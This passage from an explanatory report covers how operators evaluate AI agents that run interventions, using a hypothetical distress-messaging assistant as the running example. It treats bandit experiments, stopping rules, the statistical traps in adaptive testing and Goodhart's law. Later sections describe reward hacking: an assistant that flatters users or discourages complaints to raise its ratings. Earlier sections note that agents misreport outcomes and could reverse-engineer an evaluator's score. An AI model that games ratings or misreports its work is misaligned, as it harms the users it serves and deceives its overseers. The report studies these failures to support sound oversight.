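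*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most errors to poor experiments. It covers 6,727 attempts by 13 models to find out which variables directly affect an outcome. In the simpler half of the benchmark, where effects are linear, 94.4% of the errors the researchers could trace came from the design of the experiments rather than from reading the results. A mid-tier model found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers gave it data from well-controlled experiments, but in only 9 when they gave it the same amount of data from experiments that had not held other variables fixed.

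### When somebody else poses the question

Agents do much better when they don't have to decide what to ask. In another part of ACED, where each question names the cause and effect to examine, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% correctly in their best set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the strongest on this part, though it almost never repaired a failing system.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models a description of a situation, a set of data and a causal question. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the yes-or-no tasks on the more realistic of two exams, including those where the right response was that the data could not settle the question. Other models were worse at declining to answer, and some that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still gave an answer to about half of the unanswerable ones. All the models were also overconfident about numbers, with 95%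 intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. An assistant this overconfident might estimate its effect at −0.6 with an interval from −0.65 to −0.55, when the data justified an interval from −0.78 to −0.42.

A program that runs without error can still give the wrong answer. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) checked 426 model-written causal analyses that ran successfully. In 15.5% of them, the estimate was missing or more than 50% off. In a separate test, nine models recovered the correct estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases when they used their own design, and in 51.5% when the researchers supplied the design and technical conventions.

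Tools can supply some of that design. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Netflix uses for questions it can't settle by experiment. A person writes the plan, an agent runs a fixed set of tested methods, and a second agent looks for flaws. With the tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten datasets where the answer was known. When it had only the plan, a small sample and the location of the full data, its answers were unrelated to the true effects.

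Chou and colleagues also used a classic job-training study in which a randomised trial found that training raised earnings by $1,794. They replaced the trial's control group with people from general surveys, who differed so much from the trainees that a simple comparison made the training seem to cut earnings by $8,498 with one survey and $15,205 with the other. They disguised the data so that the model couldn't recall the published answer. With the tool, the model's median error was 19% for the first survey and 52% for the second. For the second, harder case, the critic withheld certification in 19 of 20 attempts because the two groups barely overlapped.

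For the messaging assistant, such a tool could help compare users who chose to do the exercises with those who didn't. Netflix faced a similar problem in measuring whether a new kind of entertainment kept people subscribed. Early users tend to be keener customers to begin with, and the model's estimate of the effect was four times as high without the tool as with it. As with matching, though, the tool can't adjust for traits nobody recorded. Chou and colleagues leave it to people to frame the question and judge whether the assumptions hold.

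### What an independent evaluator needs to see

An *independent evaluator* judges results by checking outcomes itself rather than relying on the agent's account of them. It doesn't have to be human. The evidence above suggests that a good model could do much of the analysis if it had sound data and a clear question. The information it needs depends on the claim it is checking.

| The assistant's claim | What would settle it | Whether the assistant's log is enough |
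| --- | --- | --- |
| It sent the exercise to 1,000 users | The record of messages sent | Yes |
| Their mean rating fell by 1.5 points | Every raw rating, and a list of who stopped replying | Only if the log holds both |
| The exercise caused the fall | Ratings from a comparison group, ideally chosen by lottery | No, unless the assistant ran a trial |
| The exercise harmed nobody | Results for each kind of user, and contact with people who left | No |
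| Users suffer less | Ratings that someone else collected, and signs such as sleep and calls to crisis lines | No |

A better reader of the log is worth having because it would catch more errors in the first row and some in the second. It could also raise objections that a single number would not show, as Park and Choi's judge did about email verification. But even an excellent reader could not help with the last row if the only evidence of how users felt was what the assistant had written about them. Someone has to collect the missing facts from the users' lives.

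The evaluator also needs the power to order new tests. If agents fail mainly at designing experiments, an evaluator that can only reanalyse the assistant's data can't answer questions the assistant forgot to test. For example, distress may fall on average even though an exercise harms some users. An evaluator might suspect that the exercise frightens people with a history of trauma, but the assistant's log can't show whether it does if the assistant never asked about that history. The evaluator could ask new users about it before randomly assigning some of them the exercise, then compare results with and without the exercise in each group.

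Most of the assistant's small changes don't need an independent evaluator. For example, a program can check whether a message contains a working link. The operator can reserve the evaluator for claims about how people are doing and for decisions that would be hard to reverse. Outside audits of the live service can also check the operator.

The assistant also doesn't have to see everything the evaluator sees. In an extra set of three runs, Park and Choi told their agent only whether each change had passed, not the number of signups. It finished with an average of 110 signups, close to the 113 it reached when it saw the numbers. Three runs are too few to rule out a real difference, but they suggest that an agent can improve when it is told only whether each change passed. Park and Choi add that, over a very long run, an agent could use the exact numbers to work out how the simulator calculated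 its score. An operator that withheld them would give the assistant less information about how the measure works.

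## Changing strategy on the evidence

An evaluator who tells the assistant only whether a change passed or failed needs a rule for deciding which. Decisions about the assistant as a whole also need a rule. After each evaluation, the operator can continue, adjust, test an alternative or stop, and it makes sense to consider these options in that order.

Suppose the operator decides before its trial that the assistant is worth running only if it lowers distress by at least 0.3 points compared with waiting.

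| Decision | Evidence it needs | Invented result, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | The whole interval is better than the minimum, and no kind of user seems to be getting worse | −0.6 (−0.78 to −0.42) |
| Adjust | The assistant helps overall, but a randomised comparison shows that one part of it does nothing or does harm | −0.6 overall, but distress is 0.2 higher on mornings after a late-night message |
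| Test an alternative | The interval includes effects on both sides of the minimum | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.07) |
| Stop | The interval rules out the minimum, or serious harms reach a preset limit | −0.05 (−0.23 to +0.13) |

In the last row, the assistant may do a little good, but even the most favourable plausible effect, 0.23 points, is below 0.3. The lack of a significant effect is not enough reason to stop. With 50 people in each group instead of 1,000, the same estimate of −0.05 would have an interval from −0.83 to +0.73, so the operator could not rule out either a benefit well above 0.3 points or a similarly large harm.

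The operator should fix the rule before the data arrive because a flexible rule makes mistakes more likely, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the assistant has no effect, and the operator checks the results after each of five equal batches of users, announcing success the first time they pass the usual 5% test. The operator will announce a false success about 14% of the time. *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, says that mid-course changes make statisticians suspicious because researchers can use them to steer a study towards the result they want, so it is better to automate the changes with a rule.

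Serious harms need their own limit, since they are too rare to show up in a mean. Suppose 1,000 people would normally have five emergency admissions in eight weeks. If the operator pauses the assistant at twelve admissions, it has only a 30% chance of catching an assistant that doubles the rate, and about a 0.5% chance of pausing a harmless one. Pausing at nine raises those chances to about 67% and 7%. Nine is probably the better limit, because missing a serious harm is far worse than pausing a harmless assistant while somebody investigates.

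### Exploring and using what looks best

An operator testing alternatives has to choose how many people get each one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes two research cultures, one aimed at understanding the world and the other at acting well in it. Splitting users equally between three message types suits the first culture because it measures all three well, but it keeps sending some people the worst type until the test ends. Sending everyone the type that looks best suits the second, but only in the short run. If the best type does badly by chance with its first ten users, an agent that always uses the type with the best results so far may never try it again. *Exploration* means trying options that don't currently look best in order to learn how good they are.

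Methods that balance the two are called *bandit algorithms*, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which pays most. One of the oldest, *Thompson sampling*, dates from 1933. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a user's rating falling by a point within a week, it works like this:

1. For each message type, treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
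2. After s successes and f failures, update to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, whose mean is (1 + s) ÷ (2 + s + f). A type that has worked for 6 of 10 users has a mean of 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58. One that has worked for 60 of 100 has a mean of 0.60 and a much narrower distribution.
3. For the next user, draw one success rate at random from each type's distribution, and send the type with the highest draw.
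4. Record the result and go back to step 2.

Each type then goes to users in proportion to the probability that it is the best. If those probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three types get about 70%, 20% and 10% of the next wave of users.

This is kind to the people in the experiment, but it soon starves the runners-up of data. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, proposed *exploration sampling* for experimenters who mainly want to pick the right option at the end. If p is the probability that an option is best, its share of the next wave is

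share = p(1 − p) ÷ (the sum of p(1 − p) over all options)

For the three message types, p(1 − p) is 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives shares of 46%, 35% and 20% (rounded, so they total 101%). No option can get more than half of a wave. Even at probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, about half the users would still get one of the two least promising types.

Kasy and Sautmann compared the methods in simulations based on published experiments in development economics. In one simulation with ten waves, exploration sampling chose the best option at the end of 98.9% of runs, Thompson sampling 98.2% and an equal split 93.3%. Participants did best under Thompson sampling, where their success rate was 4.2 percentage points lower than if everyone had received the best option, compared with 7.0 points under exploration sampling and 17.8 under an equal split. Both bandit methods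 did much better than the equal split, and the choice between them affected the participants more than the final decision.

They also tried exploration sampling in the field. Precision Agriculture for Development, a charity that gives farmers advice by phone, wanted to enrol rice farmers in one Indian state. From June 2019 it tested six ways of calling them, using 10,000 phone numbers in 17 waves of up to 600. The calls came at 10 am or 6:30 pm, with a text message an hour before, a day before or not at all. A call succeeded if the farmer answered five questions. Calling at 10 am with a text an hour before did best, succeeding 19.3% of the time. Nearly 40% of the farmers were called this way, and under 4% got the least successful option, an evening call without a text. Overall, 18.04% of calls succeeded, against an estimated 17.15% if the farmers had been split equally among the six options,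 so about 89 more farmers answered the questions.

After 10,000 calls, there was still only a 75% probability that the leading method was the best. Adapting would be harder for the messaging assistant, because the charity knew the result of each wave by the next day, while 17 waves of an eight-week distress rating would take more than two and a half years. The operator could use the next morning's rating instead, but would risk favouring messages that soothe people overnight but harm them over a month.

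Part of the theory behind exploration sampling turned out to be wrong. The original paper included a proof that the expected loss from choosing a worse option at the end shrinks as fast as possible for any method that gives half the sample to the best option. Other researchers found a counterexample in September 2021, and Kasy and Sautmann's *Correction regarding “Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice”* (2021) withdrew the claim two months later. The proof did not account for rare, unlucky experiments in which a method gives most people a bad option. Such experiments hardly affect the typical result, but they can make up most of the average loss. Under the corrected theorem, the best option's share still approaches half, and the calculated probability that it is best approaches 1 as fast as that share allows. The known counterexample needs more than 10³⁴⁷ options,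 so it gives no reason to distrust the method for choosing between six kinds of phone call.

An operator can also test a bandit algorithm before deploying it to users. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes ranking candidate algorithms on the logs of an old randomised trial, then running the best ones in a simulator where the true success rates are known. This could screen out an algorithm that settles on one option too early, though the simulator can't reproduce reactions that the old trial never recorded.

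### Two statistical traps

Suppose the operator tests ten versions of an exercise on 100 users each. With a standard deviation of 2, each version's mean has a standard error of 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2. If all ten are equally good, one of them will still come out on top. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle, so the winner will appear to beat the average version by

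1.54 × 0.2 = 0.31 points

That false gain equals half of the assistant's entire effect. It would be about 0.50 if the assistant wrote a hundred versions.

Near-ties between interventions are probably common. *Making megastudies more effective* (Bowen, Green and Simmons, 2022) examines experiments that test ten or more treatments at once, such as different text reminders about flu vaccination. It reports that the effects are often too similar to tell apart, even with tens or hundreds of thousands of participants.

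The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new users and believe only the second result. If there is no time, the operator can shrink the estimate. When the true effects of the versions differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of an observed gain likely to be real is 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so a gain of 0.31 becomes about 0.06. The winner may still be worth using, since it is as likely as any other version to be the best, but it would be a mistake to report its gain as 0.31.

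Adaptive assignment creates the other trap. Suppose 100 users try each of two equally good messages, and the one that looks better goes to the next 100 users. On average, the message that looks worse is at first underestimated by 0.11 points, and its estimate stays there because nobody tries it again. The other is at first overestimated by 0.11 points, and the extra ratings cut that error to 0.06. The operator sees a gap of 0.17 points between equally good messages, and the average of the two estimates is slightly too low.

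*A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "freezing" an option at too low a value. In one of its simulations with two identical options, a standard test raised a false alarm 10.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

More data may not reduce the bias much. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) analyses UCB1, a common algorithm that always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. When several options tie for best, the bias is comparable to the standard error, and the ratio between them falls by only about 30% as observations increase from a thousand to a million. The bias is much smaller for an option that is clearly worse, and smaller still for a single clear winner. Exploring more reduces the bias but gives more people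 worse options.

Statisticians have several remedies:

- *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each result in inverse proportion to the chance of that assignment. A user who had a 10% chance of getting her message counts ten times, and one who had a 90% chance counts 1.1 times. The operator must log these chances as it goes, and every option must always have some chance. This rules out UCB1, which leaves nothing to chance.
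- *Anytime-valid intervals* hold for any way of assigning people and however often the operator looks. The price is width. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, note that such intervals are often too wide to detect real differences, because they protect against every possible design rather than the one actually used.
- *Simulation* reruns the same algorithm many times on invented data in which the options are equal, and asks how often a gap as large as the real one appears. This brought the false alarms that Li and colleagues measured down from 10.8% to 4.9%. A version by Cho and colleagues made intervals up to 50% narrower than other methods did.

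Both traps arise together when an agent uses adaptive data to choose a new policy and to judge it. In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) deal with them by choosing a policy using data from the people seen so far, testing it only on those who come next, and weighting the results. They reanalysed an adaptive experiment on job assistance in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than the original ones, but they confirmed that tailoring the help to each person improved employment among Syrian refugees. The assistant's operator could use the same method to test whether tailored messages beat a standard one by enough to justify building them.

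None of these remedies helps if users change over time and the analyst pools the waves. Suppose two equally good messages each go to 50 users in January, when mean distress is 6 in both groups. In June, when it is 5 in both groups, 90 users get the first message and 10 get the second. The pooled means are 5.36 and 5.83, so the first message seems better by almost half a point. The operator can avoid this by comparing the messages within each wave.

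### When an agent learns from bad luck

Many agents built on language models change their strategy by writing themselves a lesson after a task, storing it, and reading it before the next one, without using any statistics. Agents' reports often don't describe outcomes accurately, and even when a lesson does, the outcome may have been luck. For example, a person will sometimes have a terrible night after a breathing exercise that usually helps.

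Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how much a chance result influences the next decision. The study used 256 invented worlds, each with a routine task such as sending invoices and two interchangeable tools. A log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other only 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the earlier run and one stored note, and said which tool it would use first. Nakayashiki fixed and published the plan beforehand, then collected 90,084 answers from eleven models in October 2026.

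In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%. Based on the log alone, the agent should carry on as before.

After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson they had written about the failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. The rate was 0.4% when they instead read either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after the same tool had succeeded. The lesson about the failure had this effect only when models were also told of the failure. When they read it after a success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs.

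Some of these switches were defensible. The lesson raised the rate by about 4 percentage points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and by about 18 points in the half where the log had no information about this. An agent might reasonably suspect that a tool that has just failed is still broken, although the lesson contained no new evidence of this.

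Good luck misled the models much less. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a failure of the better one, whether they read the lesson or the irrelevant note. One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of about 5 and 3 points. The other six were more easily misled:

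| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant note | Lesson after advice to judge the decision | Lesson from a neutral instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
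| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The last two columns show the results of two changes to the instructions. The original instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for learning from successes and failures. The failure instructions tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which assumes that the agent made a bad choice. The first change added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by the information the agent had beforehand, and warning that a single outcome proves little. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change. Both changes reduced the average, but neither worked for every model, and both had little effect on Mistral Large 4.

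Nakayashiki tested these changes only where the failure didn't indicate a real problem. An instruction that makes it easy for an agent to write "no change needed" might also stop it from noticing that a tool really has broken. The study also tested a single lesson, read once, so its results don't show whether hundreds of stored lessons would cancel out or reinforce one another.

Resistance to planted instructions did not predict resistance to self-written lessons. When the note contained only an instruction to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed it, but lessons they had written themselves misled them in more than a tenth of runs. Testing an agent's memory only with planted instructions would have missed this problem in both models.

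The messaging assistant is in a worse position than these models because distress ratings are noisy and no log shows how often each message has worked for similar users. Its operator could have it store counts and comparisons instead of general lessons. One bad night would have much less effect on a record like "Suggested 240 times; next-morning distress 0.1 lower than on evenings without it" than on a rule like "avoid breathing exercises with anxious users".

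### Four levels of evaluation

Even with good statistics, an operator can't run an eight-week trial of every change. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts, sorts evaluations of AI in development work into four levels, from quick software tests to full trials.

| Level | What it asks | Minimum the playbook recommends | What a failure might lead the assistant's operator to do |
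| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Does the AI system respond as intended? | 30 to 50 test cases reviewed by experts, with pass marks set before launch and at least one measure of safety | Rewrite its instructions or use another model |
| Product | Do people start using it and come back? | Automatic records of first and repeated use, and randomised tests of improvements | Find out where people give up |
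| User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | One measure of behaviour, a short questionnaire, an early warning of harm and a check outside the product | Change the exercises or advice |
| Impact | Do people's lives improve? | A comparison group, enough people to study important subgroups, few versions and a record of costs | Test an alternative or stop |

Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, illustrate the model level with a helpline for pregnant women. When a woman writes that she has had a headache and vomiting since yesterday and can't see properly, their example system connects her to a nurse, as it should, and scores 93%. When another woman writes that her mother-in-law is angry with her, it answers that the concern isn't medical, and scores 67%. Developers can run such tests in an afternoon and repeat them after every change.

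Digital Green's FarmerChat, an AI service that advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, has worked through most of the levels, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*. On one test of crop advice, extra training raised the share of correct information it retrieved from 0.26 to above 0.5. Removing a long registration form increased completed sign-ups by 21%. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on its advice. This persuaded the team to pay for randomised trials, which are still running.

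That is a reasonable use of the survey, but it would be a poor reason to expect a benefit. In the UK trial, most people followed GPT-4o's personal advice without any detectable gain in wellbeing. Product-level measures can also mislead, since most of Mindsurf's benefit lasted after most women had stopped using it. Low use is a good reason to find out why people leave, but a decision to continue or stop based on the assistant's effect on its users needs impact-level evidence.

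The lower levels are most useful when the assistant fails to reduce distress in a trial, because the operator can use them to find where the intervention failed. If the advice was bad, or was good but nobody read it, the operator can adjust the intervention. If people read and followed good advice but felt no better, the idea itself is probably wrong, and the operator should test a different one or stop.

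IDinsight, a research organisation that also helped publish the playbook, uses these levels in its cycle of full trials separated by quick comparisons. A team should wait until the product is stable before running the first full trial. In the quick comparisons, it can use early outcomes where final outcomes take too long to measure. The team adds each gain from these comparisons to the original estimate until it needs another full trial.

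Adding up gains is risky if each one comes from choosing the version that scored best. Suppose the trial found an effect of 0.6 points, and the operator then twice chose the best-scoring of ten equally good versions. Each choice would appear to add 0.31 points, so the operator would report an effect of about 1.2, though neither choice improved anything. The operator should add only gains that held up in a second test. Even then, the combined effect may be smaller than the sum, because two changes can help the same users in the same way.

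According to IDinsight, three kinds of change can make an old trial out of date. The people using the product or the alternatives available to them may have changed, for example because the product now reaches a different population. The product itself may have changed, as when a maths tutoring product starts to teach science. Or users may behave differently once the novelty wears off.

A change of language model belongs to the second kind, and it can happen without the operator choosing it, because companies keep revising the models they sell. The operator should at least repeat the model-level tests each time. If the old version is still available, the operator can then assign 1,000 users to each version. If the two groups' ratings are equal, the interval of ±0.18 would rule out a loss of more than about a third of the assistant's effect. The old trial remains a fair guide if the new model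 gives the same kind of help to the same kind of people. If the new model holds longer conversations, remembers users' lives or attracts people who want company, the operator needs a new trial with a comparison group, because the old one tested a different intervention.

### Stopping: No Lean Season

Evidence Action, a charity that expands programmes with good trial results, ended its No Lean Season programme in 2019. The programme gave poor rural labourers in Bangladesh money for travel so that they could find work elsewhere in the hungry months before the harvest. Early trials had found large gains in food and income. But GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* reviews four studies of such subsidies, and only two of them found that the subsidies increased migration.

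Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* explains how the charity came to close the programme. In 2018, results from a large randomised trial the year before showed that the programme had not led more people to migrate, and so had not raised incomes or consumption. The charity suspected faults in delivery, so it adjusted the programme and began another trial. In November 2018 it also paused fundraising for the programme until the new results came in.

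In early 2019 the charity heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe officials, and it ended the partnership. Investigators could not confirm that anyone had paid a bribe. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one or two years, and the charity decided that the effort would do more good elsewhere. It closed the programme before the second trial had finished, but paid for the trial to continue.

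After the disappointing trial, the charity moved from continuing the programme to adjusting and testing it. Losing its partner then made the next test too expensive for a programme whose last result had been poor. The charity said that migration subsidies might still work. An agent should likewise record whether it stopped an intervention because it did not work or because there were better uses for the money, since the reason affects whether someone should try the idea again.

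Evidence Action also had to judge whether the programme had caused harm. In January 2019 a truck fell on a shelter at a brick kiln and killed 13 people, five of them from households in the programme. Four of those five were boys aged 15 to 17, although the rules required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action commissioned an investigation. It also re-examined its trials from 2014, 2017 and 2018 and found no sign that the subsidies had increased underage migration. It could check this only because it had kept comparison groups. The accident was not the reason for closing the programme.

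### Experimenting on people in distress

A farmer in the Indian experiment risked at most an unwelcome phone call, but a badly chosen message to someone in distress can make her lose a night's sleep or put her off asking for help again.

Kasy and Sautmann leave participants' welfare out of their calculation, which they consider justified when participants are few compared with the people who will later get the chosen option. That does not fit the messaging assistant, whose 2,000 users are both the participants and most of the people it exists to help. Suppose exploration sends 400 of them (20%) a message that leaves each 0.3 points worse off than the best message would, a total loss of 120 points. If the experiment improves later support by 0.05 points per person, 2,400 future users would have to benefit to offset that loss, and the 400 may not be among them. Thompson sampling, or a mixture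 of it and exploration sampling, would suit the assistant better than exploration sampling alone. An equal split is not necessarily safer, because it keeps giving people an option after that option has started to look harmful.

Users who bear a burden for the benefit of others should agree to it. They need to know that chance decides some of what they receive, which kinds of message may vary, who sees their ratings, and that they can leave the experiment and keep the assistant. Knowing they can leave matters most for people who enrol at 7 out of 10 and would agree to almost anything to get help that evening. A member of staff should ask for consent, because an assistant that people confide in can be very persuasive. Agreement to tests of wording would not cover tests of advice about medication, so the operator would have to ask again before testing other kinds of message.

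Some experiments should not run even with participants' consent. The operator should compare options only when informed people could reasonably disagree about which is better, and should never use a lottery to decide whether someone in danger reaches a human. Once a trial has shown that the assistant helps, it becomes harder to justify withholding it from a control group. The operator could then give that group the assistant after a short wait, or compare the assistant with another good form of support.

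The agent should leave people in crisis out of its experiments and give them established care. Its results would then come from people with milder distress, so it should not assume that a message that calmed them would be safe for someone who is suicidal.

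## Why optimising a proxy can lose the target

The rules for continuing, changing or stopping an intervention all depend on measured results, so an agent that follows them well gets good at improving those results. Suppose the messaging assistant's users rate their wellbeing instead of their distress, so that higher scores are better, and the assistant can do one of three things when a user writes.

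| Action | Change in wellbeing | Change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real help | +1 | +1 |
| Flattery | 0 | +1.5 |
| Discouraging complaints | −0.5 | +2 |

An agent that maximises its users' ratings as a proxy for reducing their suffering may learn to discourage complaints. Its ratings could then rise even as users end up worse off than if it had never replied.

Old records might not have revealed this problem. Suppose that of 100 past replies, 60 helped, 35 changed nothing, 4 flattered and 1 discouraged a complaint. Wellbeing rose by 0.6 points on average, and its correlation with the rating was 0.72, which would reassure most operators. But that correlation depends on how often the assistant gave each kind of reply. Once the assistant gives only the kind with the highest rating, the rating goes up by 2 and wellbeing goes down by 0.5.

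AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a base policy, which is how the system behaves before anyone optimises the proxy. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true goal under the base policy, but maximising it achieves less of the true goal than the base policy did. The rating fits this definition, because wellbeing drops from +0.6 to −0.5.

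### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often lump together.

*Regressional* failure can happen even when no one makes a mistake, because picking the highest score favours options whose scores were raised by lucky errors. This is also why one of ten equally good exercises looked better than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. It may also be the easiest to deal with, since the operator can use statistics to estimate how far to discount the winner's score.

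In *extremal* failure, the agent pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed how it relates to the target. Among users who sleep between five and eight hours a night, those who sleep longer may feel better. An agent that maximised hours of sleep might aim for fourteen. It could make this error because it fitted a straight line to a curve, or because a different process operates at the extreme, such as sedation instead of rest.

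*Causal* failure happens when the agent's own action breaks the connection between the proxy and the target. For example, users who feel well may answer messages quickly. If the assistant sends everyone reminders, they will all answer quickly, and speed will no longer show who feels well. In the most direct version, the agent changes the measure itself, like a teacher who alters grades.

*Adversarial* failure involves someone with other aims. Suppose the operator pays a contractor for every point by which ratings rise. The contractor might advise applicants to describe themselves at their worst when they enrol, then collect the money when the applicants later answer normally. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

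These categories overlap. Discouraging complaints is a causal failure if the operator ordered it, and an adversarial one if the assistant came up with it while pursuing a score the operator set.

### How much of a measured gain is real

The regressional case has simple mathematics. For each style of message the assistant might use, let

M = W + E

where M is the measured gain, W is the true gain in wellbeing and E is the error. Suppose that W and E are independent, that both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that they have equal variance. If a style has a measured gain of m, W and E must add up to m. Since their distributions are identical, there is no reason to expect one to be larger than the other, so

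expected true gain = m ÷ 2

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the version for unequal variances:

expected true gain = m × Var(W) ÷ (Var(W) + Var(E))

The same discount shrank an apparent gain of 0.31 points to 0.06 when the operator compared ten versions of an exercise.

If true gains and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the top 1% of styles will have an average measured gain of 0.75 and an average true gain of 0.38. For the top 0.1%, the figures are 0.95 and 0.48. The operator gets half the gain it expects, but choosing more strictly still increases the true gain.

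Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this pattern benign. Among the top scorers, the score becomes a poorer guide to which one is best, yet the true gain keeps rising. They also allow the error to depend on the true gain. If the variance of the true gain is a, the variance of the error is b, and their covariance (which is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low) is c, then for high scores

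expected true gain ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

The multiplier is always positive when true gains vary more than errors, but it can be negative when errors vary more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.5 ÷ 2 = −0.25, so each point of measured gain comes with a quarter-point loss of wellbeing. The three actions in the first table follow this pattern. Their errors are 0, 1.5 and 2.5, and their true gains are 1, 0 and −0.5, so the actions that inflate the rating more do less good.

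### When the highest scores are mostly error

Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve but much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of personal wealth. Two strangers with a combined height of four metres are probably both very tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one of them probably has nearly all of it. In the same way, when errors are heavy-tailed and true gains are not, a huge measured gain is probably almost all error.

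Suppose the assistant could choose among 100,000 message styles whose true gains have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The ratings are accurate, except that one style in 1,000 has a loophole that adds 2 points to its rating. For example, it might ask for the rating so awkwardly that people give the top score just to end the conversation.

| Styles the operator keeps | Average true gain |
| --- | --- |
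| Top 10% | 0.35 |
| Top 1% | 0.49 |
| Top 0.1% | 0 |

In the top 1%, only 100 of the 1,000 styles have the loophole, and the other 900 are very good. In the top 0.1%, all 100 styles have the loophole, and on average they are no better than a style picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and light-tailed, selecting for higher and higher proxy scores can raise the true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the expected true value falls back to what it would have been without any optimisation.

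Developers often train language models with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, because a model can get an enormous average score from a few very rare exploits while behaving almost exactly as before. They also examined two open reward models, which score answers as a human judge might, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is encouraging for those two models, but the proof that the penalty can work with light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of the answers' true quality, and they probably were not.

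Further selection can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers a case where the true value has an upper limit and the proxy's error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. Under a power law, the larger the error an option needs to pass, the more its error tends to exceed that amount if it does pass. The poor options that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores.

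In this setting, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective an operator can be before it risks making things worse. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the operator should keep about half of the options. At 0.99, it can keep only the top 14%. To pick the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995, which no measure of wellbeing approaches. They also construct a worst case in which the measure's errors average zero at every level of true value but have the heaviest tails for the worst outcomes. Optimising the measure can then make the expected true value fall without limit.

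A rating from 0 to 10 limits the size of any error, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe they describe. But the loophole in the example added only 2 points, which such a scale allows. It is more useful for an operator to check whether the largest errors are bigger than the largest true gains.

### Why almost no proxy is safe to maximise

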